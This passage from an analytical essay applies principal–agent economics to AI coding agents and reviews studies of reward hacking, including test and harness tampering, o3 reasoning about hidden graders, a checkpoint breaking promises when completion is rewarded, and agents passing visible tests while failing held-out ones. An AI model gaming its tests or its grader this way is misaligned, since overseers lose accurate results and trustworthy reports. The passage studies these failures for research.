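More accurate private judgement raises Fᵘ, because an unbiased agent with a favourable judgement is more confident. It also lowers Fᵇ, because a biased agent with two unfavourable signals is more likely to fail. If the report is 76% accurate and private judgement is 75% accurate, Fᵘ is 1.13 and Fᵇ is 1.24, so no fine works. Raising the accuracy of private judgement to 80% changes Fᵘ to 1.84 and Fᵇ to 1.18. By Proposition 2, more accurate private judgement never lowers efficiency.

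That result depends on what the court is trying to punish. If the court punishes agents it believes acted against their own private judgement, whatever their preferences, then more accurate private judgement can lower efficiency too. The court cannot solve the problem by punishing inaction either. Biased agents are always more willing to act, so inaction makes an agent look unbiased.

The invoicing agent would face the same difficulty if an automated risk report warned against the redesign but the agent's own reading of the code favoured it. If the redesign failed, an overseer looking for reckless agents would have little besides the report to judge by. The more accurate such reports usually are, the harder it would be for the agent to go against one.

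### Effort moves to the tasks an employer can measure

An overseer can also distort choices by rewarding one part of a job, even without penalising failure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the basic skills that the tests covered.

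In their model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills (t₁) and higher-level thinking (t₂), at a personal cost C. The school values both but can measure only basic skills, for which it pays a bonus at rate b on top of a fixed wage. If the measurement is exact and the teacher puts some effort into each task, the best bonus rate is

b = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are how much the school gains from a little more effort on each task. C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of teaching higher-level thinking rises as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ is how fast that marginal cost rises as the teacher does more on basic skills.

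If the tasks compete for the teacher's time, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller than the value of basic skills. With B₁ and B₂ both equal to 1 and C₁₂/C₂₂ equal to 0.6, the best bonus rate is 0.4. If work on basic skills makes higher-level thinking easier to teach, C₁₂ is negative. With a ratio of −0.3, the best rate rises to 1.3 because the bonus now encourages both tasks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be best, even for a worker who does not mind risk (Proposition 1). In their example, a client can measure whether a builder remodelling a house finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail. The job is worthless without attention to detail, and the builder finds the two kinds of effort equally tiring. Without a bonus, the builder is willing to do some work and will divide it as the client asks. Any bonus for speed, however small, moves all the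 effort to speed and makes the job worthless.

A better measure of speed cannot hurt a client who sets the bonus this carefully, because the client can ignore it, but it can hurt a client who rewards whatever is measurable.

### The same theory applied to AI agents

Wang and Huang (2026) apply multitask theory to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had already used principal–agent theory in 2020 to study rewards that leave out part of what people want, as *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) notes. Wang and Huang make the stronger claim that any optimised agent will put too little effort into qualities its evaluation does not cover.

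In one model, a result has N separate qualities, at least two, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The agent has limited effort and responds to the evaluation. Each tool adds a quality that somebody would need to check, and so does a fixed share of the pairs of tools, so N grows roughly with the square of the number of tools.

The agent divides its effort as if each quality had the weight

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it
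- (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation does not cover it

where wᵢ is the quality's true value to the overseer and rᵢ is its reward. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which reward drives the agent, so 1 − λ plays much the same part as the outcome weight in the disclosure models. Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

Suppose an agent has 100 units of effort to divide between correctness, which the tests cover, and ease of maintenance, which they do not. Both have a true value of 1, the reward for correctness is 1, λ is 0.5, and each quality improves with the square root of effort. The agent gives correctness a weight of 1 and ease of maintenance a weight of 0.5, so it puts 80 units into correctness and 20 into ease of maintenance. This produces about 5% less value than an even split, which would be best. If λ is 0.9, the agent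 puts 99 units into correctness and the loss rises to about 23%.

Proposition 1 generalises this example. As long as the evaluation omits some quality and λ is above zero, the agent puts too little effort into the omitted qualities, and the result is worth less than it could be. Wang and Huang also define a distortion index, which is the agent's weight on a quality divided by that quality's true value. The index is lowest for the omitted qualities, and they say developers could compute it before deploying a model.

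Wang and Huang state in Proposition 2 that if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero. They conclude that the distortion then becomes steadily worse.

### Whether these results hold for trained models

Proposition 1 follows from the weights, but the weights depend on more than the assumption that evaluation is limited. If a grader gave a single score equal to the result's full true value, Wang and Huang would count it as covering one dimension, because a single number can guide the agent in only one direction. Yet every quality would raise that score, so an agent maximising it would divide its effort perfectly. The distortion comes from qualities that earn no reward or the wrong reward. Real graders make such errors, so some distortion is likely, but how much depends on the errors.

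Proposition 2 has a larger gap. Its last step relies on distortion rising as coverage falls, which Proposition 1 does not establish. If the evaluation covers nothing, the agent's weights are all (1 − λ)wᵢ, which is proportional to the true values, so there is no distortion.

In the square-root example, with many equally valuable qualities, λ at one half and a reward of 1 for each covered quality, the agent loses nothing when the evaluation covers none of the qualities. The loss peaks at 5.7% when the evaluation covers a third of them and returns to zero when it covers them all. In this example, adding tests to an agent that had none would at first make its choices worse.

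How strongly the overseer rewards the covered qualities matters at least as much as how many it covers. Suppose the evaluation covers one quality in a hundred. The agent loses about half a percent of the value if the reward for that quality is 1, but about 80% if the reward is 100, which is as much as all the qualities together are worth. An agent with many tools and few checks could therefore be nearly harmless or very wasteful, depending on that reward.

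The proofs also assume that effort on one quality does nothing for the others, though careful reasoning about correctness might make code easier to maintain. Wang and Huang say that relaxing this assumption would reduce the distortion without eliminating it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula suggests that the assumption matters more than that, because rewarding one task can increase effort on a second task that makes the first easier.

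Finally, a trained model need not behave as if it had solved this allocation problem. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse the training itself. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones, and they treat training as a continuous climb towards higher reward. The incorrect share of accepted responses, q, grows if and only if

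(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

G stands for correct responses, H for accepted incorrect ones and N for rejected ones. Each s is the direction of parameter change that most quickly raises the log-probability of that group. The second term is never negative, and for given directions it grows with q. The first term is positive if changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. If the first term is negative enough to outweigh the second, the share of accepted errors falls.

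The algebra requires only that the verifier reward G and H equally, so G could also stand for redesigns that pass the tests and H for patches that pass. In the simplest case, the model has one response of each kind and training can adjust each one's score separately. The condition then reduces to q > ½, so training increases the share of patches if they make up 60% of the passing work at the start, but reduces it if they make up 40%. The loss that Wang and Huang call inevitable therefore depends on what the model already tends to do and how its training generalises.

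When Moya and colleagues trained a language model against an imperfect verifier, the model's reward rose while its correctness fell. They also prove that one cannot detect this from the verifier's records, because the records would be the same if every accepted response were correct.

Other findings about reward hacking are limited evidence of whether models neglect unmeasured qualities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, distinguishes putting too little effort into unmeasured qualities from exploiting tests or manipulating the program that runs them, and warns against combining them into one rate. It cites a benchmark of exploits on which DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.6% and R1-Zero, a version of that model with further reinforcement learning, scored 13.9%. These scores do not show whether either model neglected unmeasured qualities, because the benchmark measures only exploits.

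*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) includes a version of the distortion index in a software toolkit for studying reward models, the learned graders that developers use in training. This version measures how poorly a set of probes covers each quality, so a high score marks a neglected quality, whereas in Wang and Huang's version a low score does. Nadaf's version can identify qualities that an evaluation covers poorly, but showing that a trained agent neglects them would require measuring the agent's work.

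Experiments on incentives also need to separate unwillingness from inability. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) tests fourteen open-weight models and four frontier models in a game where an agent can keep a local reward or give up reward to reveal a hazard facing another agent. Two frontier models, Muse and Opus, completed the whole sequence from query to warning to safe decision about as well as the game allowed. The open-weight models had trouble using the information once they had it, which better incentives might not fix.

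### Who bears the loss

The agent bears the loss in the model of Ben-Porath and colleagues, but in the models here it falls mainly on other people.

| Model | Who bears the loss | Does full verification remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rommeswinkel | The public, and the firm if it cares about actual emissions | Yes, if the firm can prove every state |
| Kuvalekar and colleagues | Society, and unbiased agents who give up good projects | Yes, if the report is always right |
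| Holmstrom and Milgrom | The employer, if the fixed wage adjusts to keep the worker no worse off | Yes, if the employer can measure every task exactly |
| Wang and Huang | The overseer | Only if the rewards are also in proportion to true values |

The court could also reach full verification if it could see the agent's private judgement as well as the report, and could commit to fining only those failures where both were unfavourable. Biased agents would then avoid bad projects, and unbiased agents could undertake good ones without fear of a fine.

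In Wang and Huang's model, an agent can misallocate effort even when the evaluation covers every quality. Suppose the evaluation covers two equally valuable qualities but rewards one at 9 and the other at 1.2, with λ at one half and square-root returns as before. The agent puts less than 5% of its effort into the second quality and loses about 16% of the value. Because the agent has a limited budget, its effort on each quality depends on how that quality's distortion index compares with the others. Wang and Huang take any index above 1 as a sign of too much effort, but the second quality has an index of 1.1 and gets too little.

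## How the bias arises in AI agents, and where the economic model does not fit

The model of Ben-Porath and colleagues describes managers who watch a share price and politicians who want to win re-election. An AI agent has neither concern, but most parts of the model have a counterpart in how developers train and use agents. The observer fits worst because a test suite does not form beliefs. This difference changes when the bias appears and who bears the loss.

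### The parts of the model in an AI system

During training, an agent's reward plays the role of the manager's share price. After training, selection by score and approval from users play a similar role. The agent receives no money from any of these. The closest human case in Ben-Porath and colleagues is a firm whose senior management gives a project to another division if it seems to be going badly.

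The outcome weight α stands for whatever leads an agent to serve the company's real aims when no check rewards it, such as earlier training to follow users' intentions. Wang and Huang's λ measures the opposite tendency. Nobody can read either number off a model's parameters, and Wang and Huang require only that the agent behave as if it maximised a weighted sum of reward and true value. They suggest a test from consumer theory, in which researchers would vary the agent's budget of tokens (the units of text it processes) and the number of tokens each kind of effort uses, and check whether its choices are consistent enough for any such sum to explain them.

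In the economic model, the observer never sees which project the agent chose. A company can usually see that its agent wrote a patch, because it can read the changed files, but it may never learn of a redesign that the agent considered and dropped. Whether the choice is visible matters a great deal when the observer is rational. If the observer could see the project and knew its odds, the observer's beliefs would match the project's expected value on average, whatever the agent disclosed. The agent would then do best by making the first-best choice. A test suite, however, gives the same result whether or not anyone can see the choice. *The Verification Horizon* points out that test-driven rewards depend only on the final state of the code.

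The evidence consists of test results, proof checks and benchmark scores. An agent that runs its own tests and writes its own summary can leave out the failures. But if the overseer's system runs the tests, the overseer sees the results whether they are good or bad. In the economic model, that would be enough to remove the bias, even if success were much easier to prove for some options than for others.

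The economic model also assumes that nobody can forge evidence, but agents sometimes can. *The Verification Horizon* reports an automated review of one model's attempts at software tasks, which found signs of tampering with the tests in 3.7% of attempts and with the program that runs them in 8.3%. These attempts passed 47% and 41% of the time, respectively, compared with an average of 60%, so tampering did not reliably earn reward in that setting.

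### A scoring rule that does not adjust

Suppose the patch and the redesign of the invoicing service would both work. The patch is worth 6 and the redesign 10, as before. The tests confirm the patch with probability 0.9 and the redesign with probability 0.4. The tests may reject a sound redesign because they check incidental details of the old code. *The Verification Horizon* describes tests so closely tied to one implementation that they require a typographical error in the output.

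Let the scoring rule credit confirmed work with its full value and unconfirmed work with nothing. If an option is worth v and the tests confirm it with probability p, the agent's expected payoff is

αv + (1 − α)pv

| | Patch | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 6 | 10 |
| Chance that the tests confirm it | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Payoff if α = 0 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Payoff if α = 0.2 | 5.52 | 5.2 |
| Payoff if α = 0.3 | 5.58 | 5.8 |

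Choosing the redesign over the patch adds 4 to true value and lowers the expected score by 1.4. The agent therefore chooses the redesign only if 4α is greater than 1.4(1 − α), which requires α to be above about 0.26. If α is lower, the agent chooses the patch, even though it hides nothing in this example.

Real tests are usually cruder than this rule because they give the same reward for any pass. If a pass earns 6 for either option, the expected scores are 5.4 for the patch and 2.4 for the redesign. The agent then chooses the redesign only if α is above about 0.43.

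A rational observer who knew both options would never let the no-evidence belief x̂ fall below 6, because both are worth at least 6. If the observer expects the patch, x̂ is 6, and with α at zero the agent would switch to the redesign because doing so would give it 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6. If the observer expects the redesign, x̂ is 10 and the agent gains nothing by writing the patch. The redesign is therefore the only equilibrium, even though the agent can withhold evidence and the redesign is harder to prove.

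The two overseers differ in the credit they give to unconfirmed work. If the scoring rule gave such work a fixed credit of c, no higher than 6, an agent with α at zero would expect 5.4 + 0.1c from the patch and 4 + 0.6c from the redesign. It would choose the redesign once c passed 2.8. Few developers would want that rule, because an agent that broke the invoicing service would get the same credit. A rational observer who suspected broken work would also lower x̂, but only as far as the suspicion was justified, whereas a rule that fixes the credit at zero gives zero however often the unconfirmed work turns out to be good.

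The loss also falls on the company, whereas in the economic model it falls on the agent. Under the fixed rule, the agent averages 5.4 with the patch and would average 4.0 with the redesign, while the company receives work worth 6 instead of 10. The company may even draw the wrong conclusion from its records, because they show a pass rate of 90% and the redesign would have produced 40%.

Human users fall somewhere between a test suite and a rational observer. They can give a promising redesign some credit before there is proof of its value, and revise their opinion as they use it. But developers who collect reactions at the end of a session will miss most of what users later learn about maintenance.

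### Training that reinforces whatever passed

An agent can acquire the bias without reasoning about tests. Suppose a model attempts the invoicing repair ten times during training and writes five patches and five redesigns. If patches pass 90% of the time and redesigns 40%, the average reward is 0.65. Patches score 0.25 above that on average and redesigns 0.25 below, so training makes patches more likely.

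The group average adjusts to the agent's behaviour, as x̂ does. But the algorithm subtracts the same average from every attempt, so the adjustment cannot change which option scores higher.

A simpler training method keeps the attempts that pass and teaches the model to imitate them. If the model reproduces the mix of solutions in its training data, each round multiplies the odds of a redesign by 0.4/0.9. A model that starts out writing redesigns half the time would write them 31% of the time after one round, 16% after two and 8% after three.

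The difference in pass rates causes this shift, but training may rarely compare the options. If only one attempt in a hundred is a redesign, about 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no redesigns.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes learned behaviour of this kind from reward-seeking, in which a model forms beliefs about its grader and acts on them. An agent with a trained habit of writing patches may keep writing them when nobody runs any tests, whereas a reward-seeking agent should change its behaviour once it believes that the grader rewards something else.

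### Agents that reason about the grader

Some models reason about how their work will be judged. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call this metagaming in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog. They use the word for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario, whether or not the model is right about it.

Researchers followed OpenAI's reasoning model o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Metagaming became more common in both alignment tests and difficult engineering tasks. In some reasoning traces, the model speculated about hidden tests, and it searched its environment more often for a grader. In one test, metagaming rose while the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase there. More recent training runs at OpenAI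 showed a similar rise.

Later training did not always remove metagaming. On an impossible coding task, 62% of samples contained it before that training, and 58% did in the deployed model. But in a test that gave the model a reason to falsify logs, the rate fell from 55% to 3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing such thoughts down.

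Written metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But metagaming can be absent from reasoning traces. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by the AI developer Anthropic about its model Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

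A reasoning trace that mentions a grader does not show that thinking about the grader changed the outcome. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, reasoning about oversight and reward increased during training, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what a model believed about its grader and measured what it then did. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The documents described only these preferences, not how AI models respond to them. Both copies then worked on the same tasks.

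The difference in their behaviour is

R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

where R is how often the model's code has feature f, G is the grader and D is the other party, here the users. A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues set the two parties against each other because a model that learns only what its grader likes may assume that users like it too. It could then follow the grader's preference in order to please the users.

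They applied the method to four checkpoints saved during o3's reinforcement learning, again before safety training. The tendency to side with the grader grew during training, averaged over 14 coding evaluations. Differences between the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python tasks and smaller and less certain on a set of agentic programming exercises.

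They also tested cases where completing the task conflicted with honesty. A late checkpoint broke an explicit promise in 87% of runs after learning from the documents that the grader rewards completion, and in 9% after learning that it rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint already broke its promise in close to 87% of runs before it saw any documents, so most of the difference between its two rates came from learning that honesty would earn reward.

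This is good evidence that beliefs about a grader can influence what a model does, and that training can strengthen the effect. It is weaker evidence about how common the effect is in the agents people use, because the o3 results come from a single training run, the tasks were mostly short, and training on the documents may have altered the models in unintended ways.

Models also seem to respond much more strongly to explicit incentives. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) gave language models the same menu of possible reports under two audit policies. Truthful reporting had the highest expected payoff under one policy, and leaving information out had the highest under the other. When the menu showed each report's expected payoff, models almost always chose the report with the highest one. They chose the truthful report much less often when they had to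 work out the best choice from a description of the policy.

The invoicing agent also has to estimate the chance that a sound redesign will pass, because nobody tells it the figure is 40%. If it makes no estimate, or a bad one, its reasoning may produce little bias. Reinforcement during training can produce the bias without any such estimate.

### Three explanations for an inferior result that passes

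A company that receives the patch cannot tell from the code alone why its agent wrote it. The agent may have been unable to produce a sound redesign. It may have been able to produce one but not thought of doing so, or not realised that a redesign would be worth more. Or it may have known that the redesign was better and chosen the patch because the tests would confirm that the patch worked.

*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which agents build a whole software project from a written description, shows how much the first two explanations can matter. Agents normally work without seeing the tests. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 could see every test in advance, its pass rate rose from 40.2% to 59.4%, so part of the original shortfall probably came from not knowing exactly what the tests required. Most of the remaining failures look like inability, because the agent could see the tests and still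 did not pass them.

An experiment could separate the explanations by keeping the options fixed and varying only what the agent expects somebody to check. Researchers would prepare many tasks like the invoicing repair, each with a patch and a redesign as options. They would first have the agent carry out each option, and engineers would measure the true value of the results, for example by timing how long it takes to add a new tax rule. In separate sessions with no check, the researchers would ask the agent to suggest approaches and rank them by their value to the company.

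The agent would then choose between the two options from the same written menu under two conditions. In the first, it would expect the company to run only the tests, on the day the work is finished. In the second, it would expect the company to measure later maintenance as well, and to weight that measurement heavily enough for the redesign to score higher.

| Explanation | Result when told to redesign | Option it ranks first | Choice if only the tests count | Choice if maintenance counts too |
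|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could not do better | Poor | Either | Patch | Patch |
| Did not know of anything better | Sound | Patch | Patch | Patch |
| Knew, and chose what the tests would confirm | Sound | Redesign | Patch | Redesign |
| Trained habit of writing patches | Sound | Redesign | Patch | Patch |

An agent that had never thought of a redesign might rank one first as soon as it saw the menu, so the researchers should record the agent's own suggestions before showing it the menu. They should also describe the company's aims, including easy maintenance, in the same words in both conditions. Otherwise an agent that expects its work to be checked only by the tests could reasonably infer that the company wants only a quick repair. The agent should not see the tests, because it would learn about the requirements from them as well as about the check.

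A trained habit would not respond to the announcement, so researchers would have to change the training to detect its cause. They could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding one only for passing the tests and the other for later maintenance as well. They could then compare the copies' choices on new tasks that don't mention a check.

Varying the announced odds would also give a rough estimate of α. Suppose the researchers keep the patch's chance of confirmation at 90%, gradually raise the redesign's, and credit confirmed work with its full value. An agent that maximised only its expected score would switch to the redesign at 54%, where both options have an expected score of 5.4. An agent that switched at 50% would accept an expected score 0.4 lower in exchange for a gain of 4 in true value, which implies an α of about 0.09.

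No published experiment on language models appears to follow this design, though several vary the check in other ways. *Building to the Test* (2026) asked coding agents to build a software library and changed only the check. Agents that could use the tests while working passed them but left the library unused or missing, and agents without the tests left it incomplete. The check affected what the agents delivered, but access to the tests also changed what they knew, and the comparison doesn't show whether they could have built the library properly.

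*Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) compared how the language model GPT-OSS-20B handled a code repair when the prompt read like an evaluation and when it read like a real request. With high reasoning effort, the model followed the required format in all 19 attempts with the evaluation prompt, but in only 14 of 19 with the other. The number of attempts that met all the requirements barely differed, with 8 for the evaluation prompt and 7 for the other. Samples this small can reveal only large effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% in how often an agent chooses a particular kind of patch, a study would need nearly 100 attempts in each condition.

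The experiment by Højmark and colleagues comes closest, because it keeps the task fixed and changes only what the model believes the grader rewards. But its coding choices were matters of style, so neither option was better. The same method could test the invoicing choice, using two copies of a model. Both would learn from the documents that companies value maintenance. One would also learn that graders run only same-day tests, and the other that graders measure later maintenance too.

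## Coding agents: solutions that pass the tests and fall short of the aim

Several studies of coding agents take work that has passed one check and apply a stricter one, such as a second set of tests or a review by the people who maintain the code. The work usually falls far short on the stricter check. But an agent may fall short because it chose a solution that the first check would confirm or because it could not do better, and most of these studies don't show which.

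### Features that work separately but not together

An agent can build a program that passes a separate test for every feature but whose features do not work together. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far this happens on 30 tasks, each of which requires building a whole system. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines of code, for a parser for the JSON data format, to about 110,000 lines, for an operating-system kernel.

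The agent receives a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, which it can run while it works. Each visible test covers one feature. For a database, one test might join two tables and another might group the results. The agent never sees a second set of tests, which combine the features, for example in a single query that joins two tables and groups the result. The specification says that people will use the features together, and for every task a reference solution passes both sets. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat any positive gap between the two pass rates as reward hacking:

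Δ = pass rate on the visible tests − pass rate on the held-out tests

The experiments used Codex with the model GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models, for about 2,000 runs in all. In most settings the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, so those scores were of little use for comparing them. Scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code's held-out scores were 43 to 48 percentage points below its visible scores, depending on the search method the surrounding program used.

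The gap grows with the size of the system. In their abstract, Zhao and colleagues report that it grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code. In the main text the figure is about 27 and describes the 90th percentile, meaning runs with unusually large gaps. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (reported R² of 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

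Larger tasks also have thinner visible tests, as the benchmark's own averages show:

| Size of the reference solution | Average lines of code | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

The growth may therefore come as much from poorer test coverage as from longer work. Zhao and colleagues similarly attribute it to possible interactions between features multiplying much faster than tests of single features.

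Models that score higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, have smaller gaps, but even the highest-scoring models still have one. Longer searches did not reliably narrow the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and for Codex and Claude Code it rose in the later steps.

The same team had earlier found a similar pattern on smaller tasks, in which agents tried to speed up 43 short programs for graphics processors. The visible score measured each program's speed by itself, and the hidden score measured whether a whole training run became faster. The share of tasks where the visible score improved but the hidden one did not rose from 26% after 10 steps to 58% after 100. Some of that rise would happen anyway, because more programs become faster in isolation as the search continues.

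The gap is an imperfect measure of quality. On the task of building a C compiler, some programs had a gap of zero because they did not work at all. A gap can also come from something that nobody thought to test. Under continuous human supervision, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a different C compiler of 186,000 lines that passed a standard suite of over 900 C programs. On the SpecBench task, this compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. It handled valid programs well, including those that combined features, but it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject, which accounted for nearly all of the 14.5-point gap. Invalid programs made up 61 of the 299 held-out tests, and the suite that guided the compiler's development had none.

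Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too. But an agent that overlooked the requirement would leave the same gap as one that skipped it because no test checked for it.

### What maintainers would accept

Both sets of tests in SpecBench check how a program behaves, so neither would detect the main benefit of the invoicing redesign, which is that engineers can later change the code safely. Maintainers, who look after a software project and decide which changes to merge, care about this.

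Four active maintainers of the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. Nearly all had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change, and they decided whether they would merge it or ask for more work.

Such decisions vary between reviewers, so the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Dividing an agent's acceptance rate by 0.68 corrects for this strictness, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. Changes that failed the tests counted as rejected. On average, the agents' acceptance rate was 35 percentage points below their test pass rate before the correction and 24 points below it afterwards, with a standard error of 2.7 for the corrected difference. Even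 after the correction, maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

They gave three main reasons. Some changes did not fix the reported problem, some broke other code, and some were poorly written, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes failed to fix the problem. Fewer of Claude Opus 4's changes failed the tests, and more fell short only in code quality.

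Poor code that works most closely resembles the invoicing patch. A change that leaves the fault in place is an outright failure that the tests missed, and it would be strange for an agent to prefer such a change if the agent knew the fault remained.

The agents may have been capable of acceptable work despite these rejections. Each had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer's comments, and better prompting might have prevented many of the complaints. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Acceptance rates seemed to rise about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but this trend was uncertain and much weaker among models that led the field at release.

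In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, present a benchmark based on whether a project's maintainer would merge a change. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and also wrote the grading criteria. Some criteria are blockers, which cover faults that would stop a maintainer from merging the change. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. One that passes them all gets a weighted score, which includes lesser matters such as readability.

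In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 came second on the hardest 50 with 6.3%.

In one task, the agent must send every warning in a C++ program through a single new function. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same warning either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if somebody later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first lines will go to the new place. The project's maintainer treated this flaw as a reason to block the change.

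Like the invoicing patch, the result works today but makes a later change harder. A preference for certifiable work cannot easily explain this, because the tidier version would have passed the same output test and needed no more code. Opus 4.8 probably did not notice the difference or did not think it mattered.

FrontierCode's scores also don't separate poor code from broken code, because blockers include ordinary errors. The grading is hard for outsiders to check because Cognition, which sells a coding agent, keeps the tasks private so that models cannot train on them. Lu and colleagues say that the benchmark's false-positive rate is 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, but they also give 81% as the reduction in all misclassifications.

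The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that an audit by OpenAI's agents and a researcher found faults in 27% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and that five software developers found faults in 34%. Some tests let incomplete solutions pass, which makes the benchmark easy to beat without doing all the work a task asks for. Others rejected solutions that worked, including a test that expected two spaces where the instructions asked for one. A stricter check can therefore reject good work, so not every failure should be treated as the agent's fault.

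### The models of autumn 2026

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests newer models on larger changes. Its reference solutions modify an average of 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and its tasks have more blockers. Many of the criteria concern thoroughness, meaning that the agent meets unstated requirements it should infer from the instructions and the existing code. For example, if the prompt reports a bug that also exists in a similar piece of code, a thorough agent fixes it in both places.

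| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The two leading models lost about 10 points on the new version, and the other six that Cognition compared lost between 19 and 27. Difficulty explains this pattern more simply than a preference for easily certified success, because an agent has to understand a good deal of the code to find the second bug. An agent that fixes only the reported bug may be doing the least that a test would confirm, but if that were the main cause, there would be no obvious reason for the most capable models to lose so much less.

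The comparison cannot settle the question, because the tasks also became larger and more varied when the criteria became stricter. Differences between models may also come partly from the programs that run them. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, lists several of these programs, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, in *FrontierCode 1.1*, its description of the earlier version.

### Training on tests that accept wrong programs

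These benchmarks measure finished agents, so they cannot show whether weak checks during training made the agents worse. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* by training two copies of a small, 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 short Python problems. The training differed only in the tests that decided the reward. One copy's reward came from the problems' original tests, about three per problem, which some wrong programs pass. The other's came from a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. Zhang repeated the training with five random seeds and then with two other model families, and registered the main analyses before collecting the data for them.

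After 400 training steps, the copy trained on the stricter tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on 292 new problems than the copy trained on the weak tests. The 90% confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.74, well inside the 1.5 points that Zhang had chosen in advance as the largest acceptable loss. The copy trained on the weak tests had earned 8.37 points more reward in training, but this score was inflated and did not reflect greater ability on new problems.

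The weak tests rewarded bad code. Zhang examined all 2,821 of the first model's solutions that earned a reward but failed the stricter tests. About 48% were wrong (95% interval, 36% to 61%). In most of the others, the fault lay outside the solution, for example in a stricter test that rejected correct code. The wrong rewards were concentrated on particular problems. Before training, Zhang had used samples from the untrained model to find problems whose original tests let wrong programs through. On those problems, 46% of the rewarded solutions failed the stricter tests, compared with 2% on the rest.

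Even so, the models did not learn to produce more of these solutions. Their share of the rewarded work started near its long-run level and did not grow. Longer runs of 800 steps showed no growth either, although they could have missed a moderate rise in one of the two model families tested. Zhang also sampled the untrained models on 11 problems where a particular wrong answer kept earning rewards. On 9 of them, that answer was already at least as common among the wrong solutions that the weak tests accepted as it was during training. The weak tests seem to have left existing errors uncorrected without teaching the models to make them more often.

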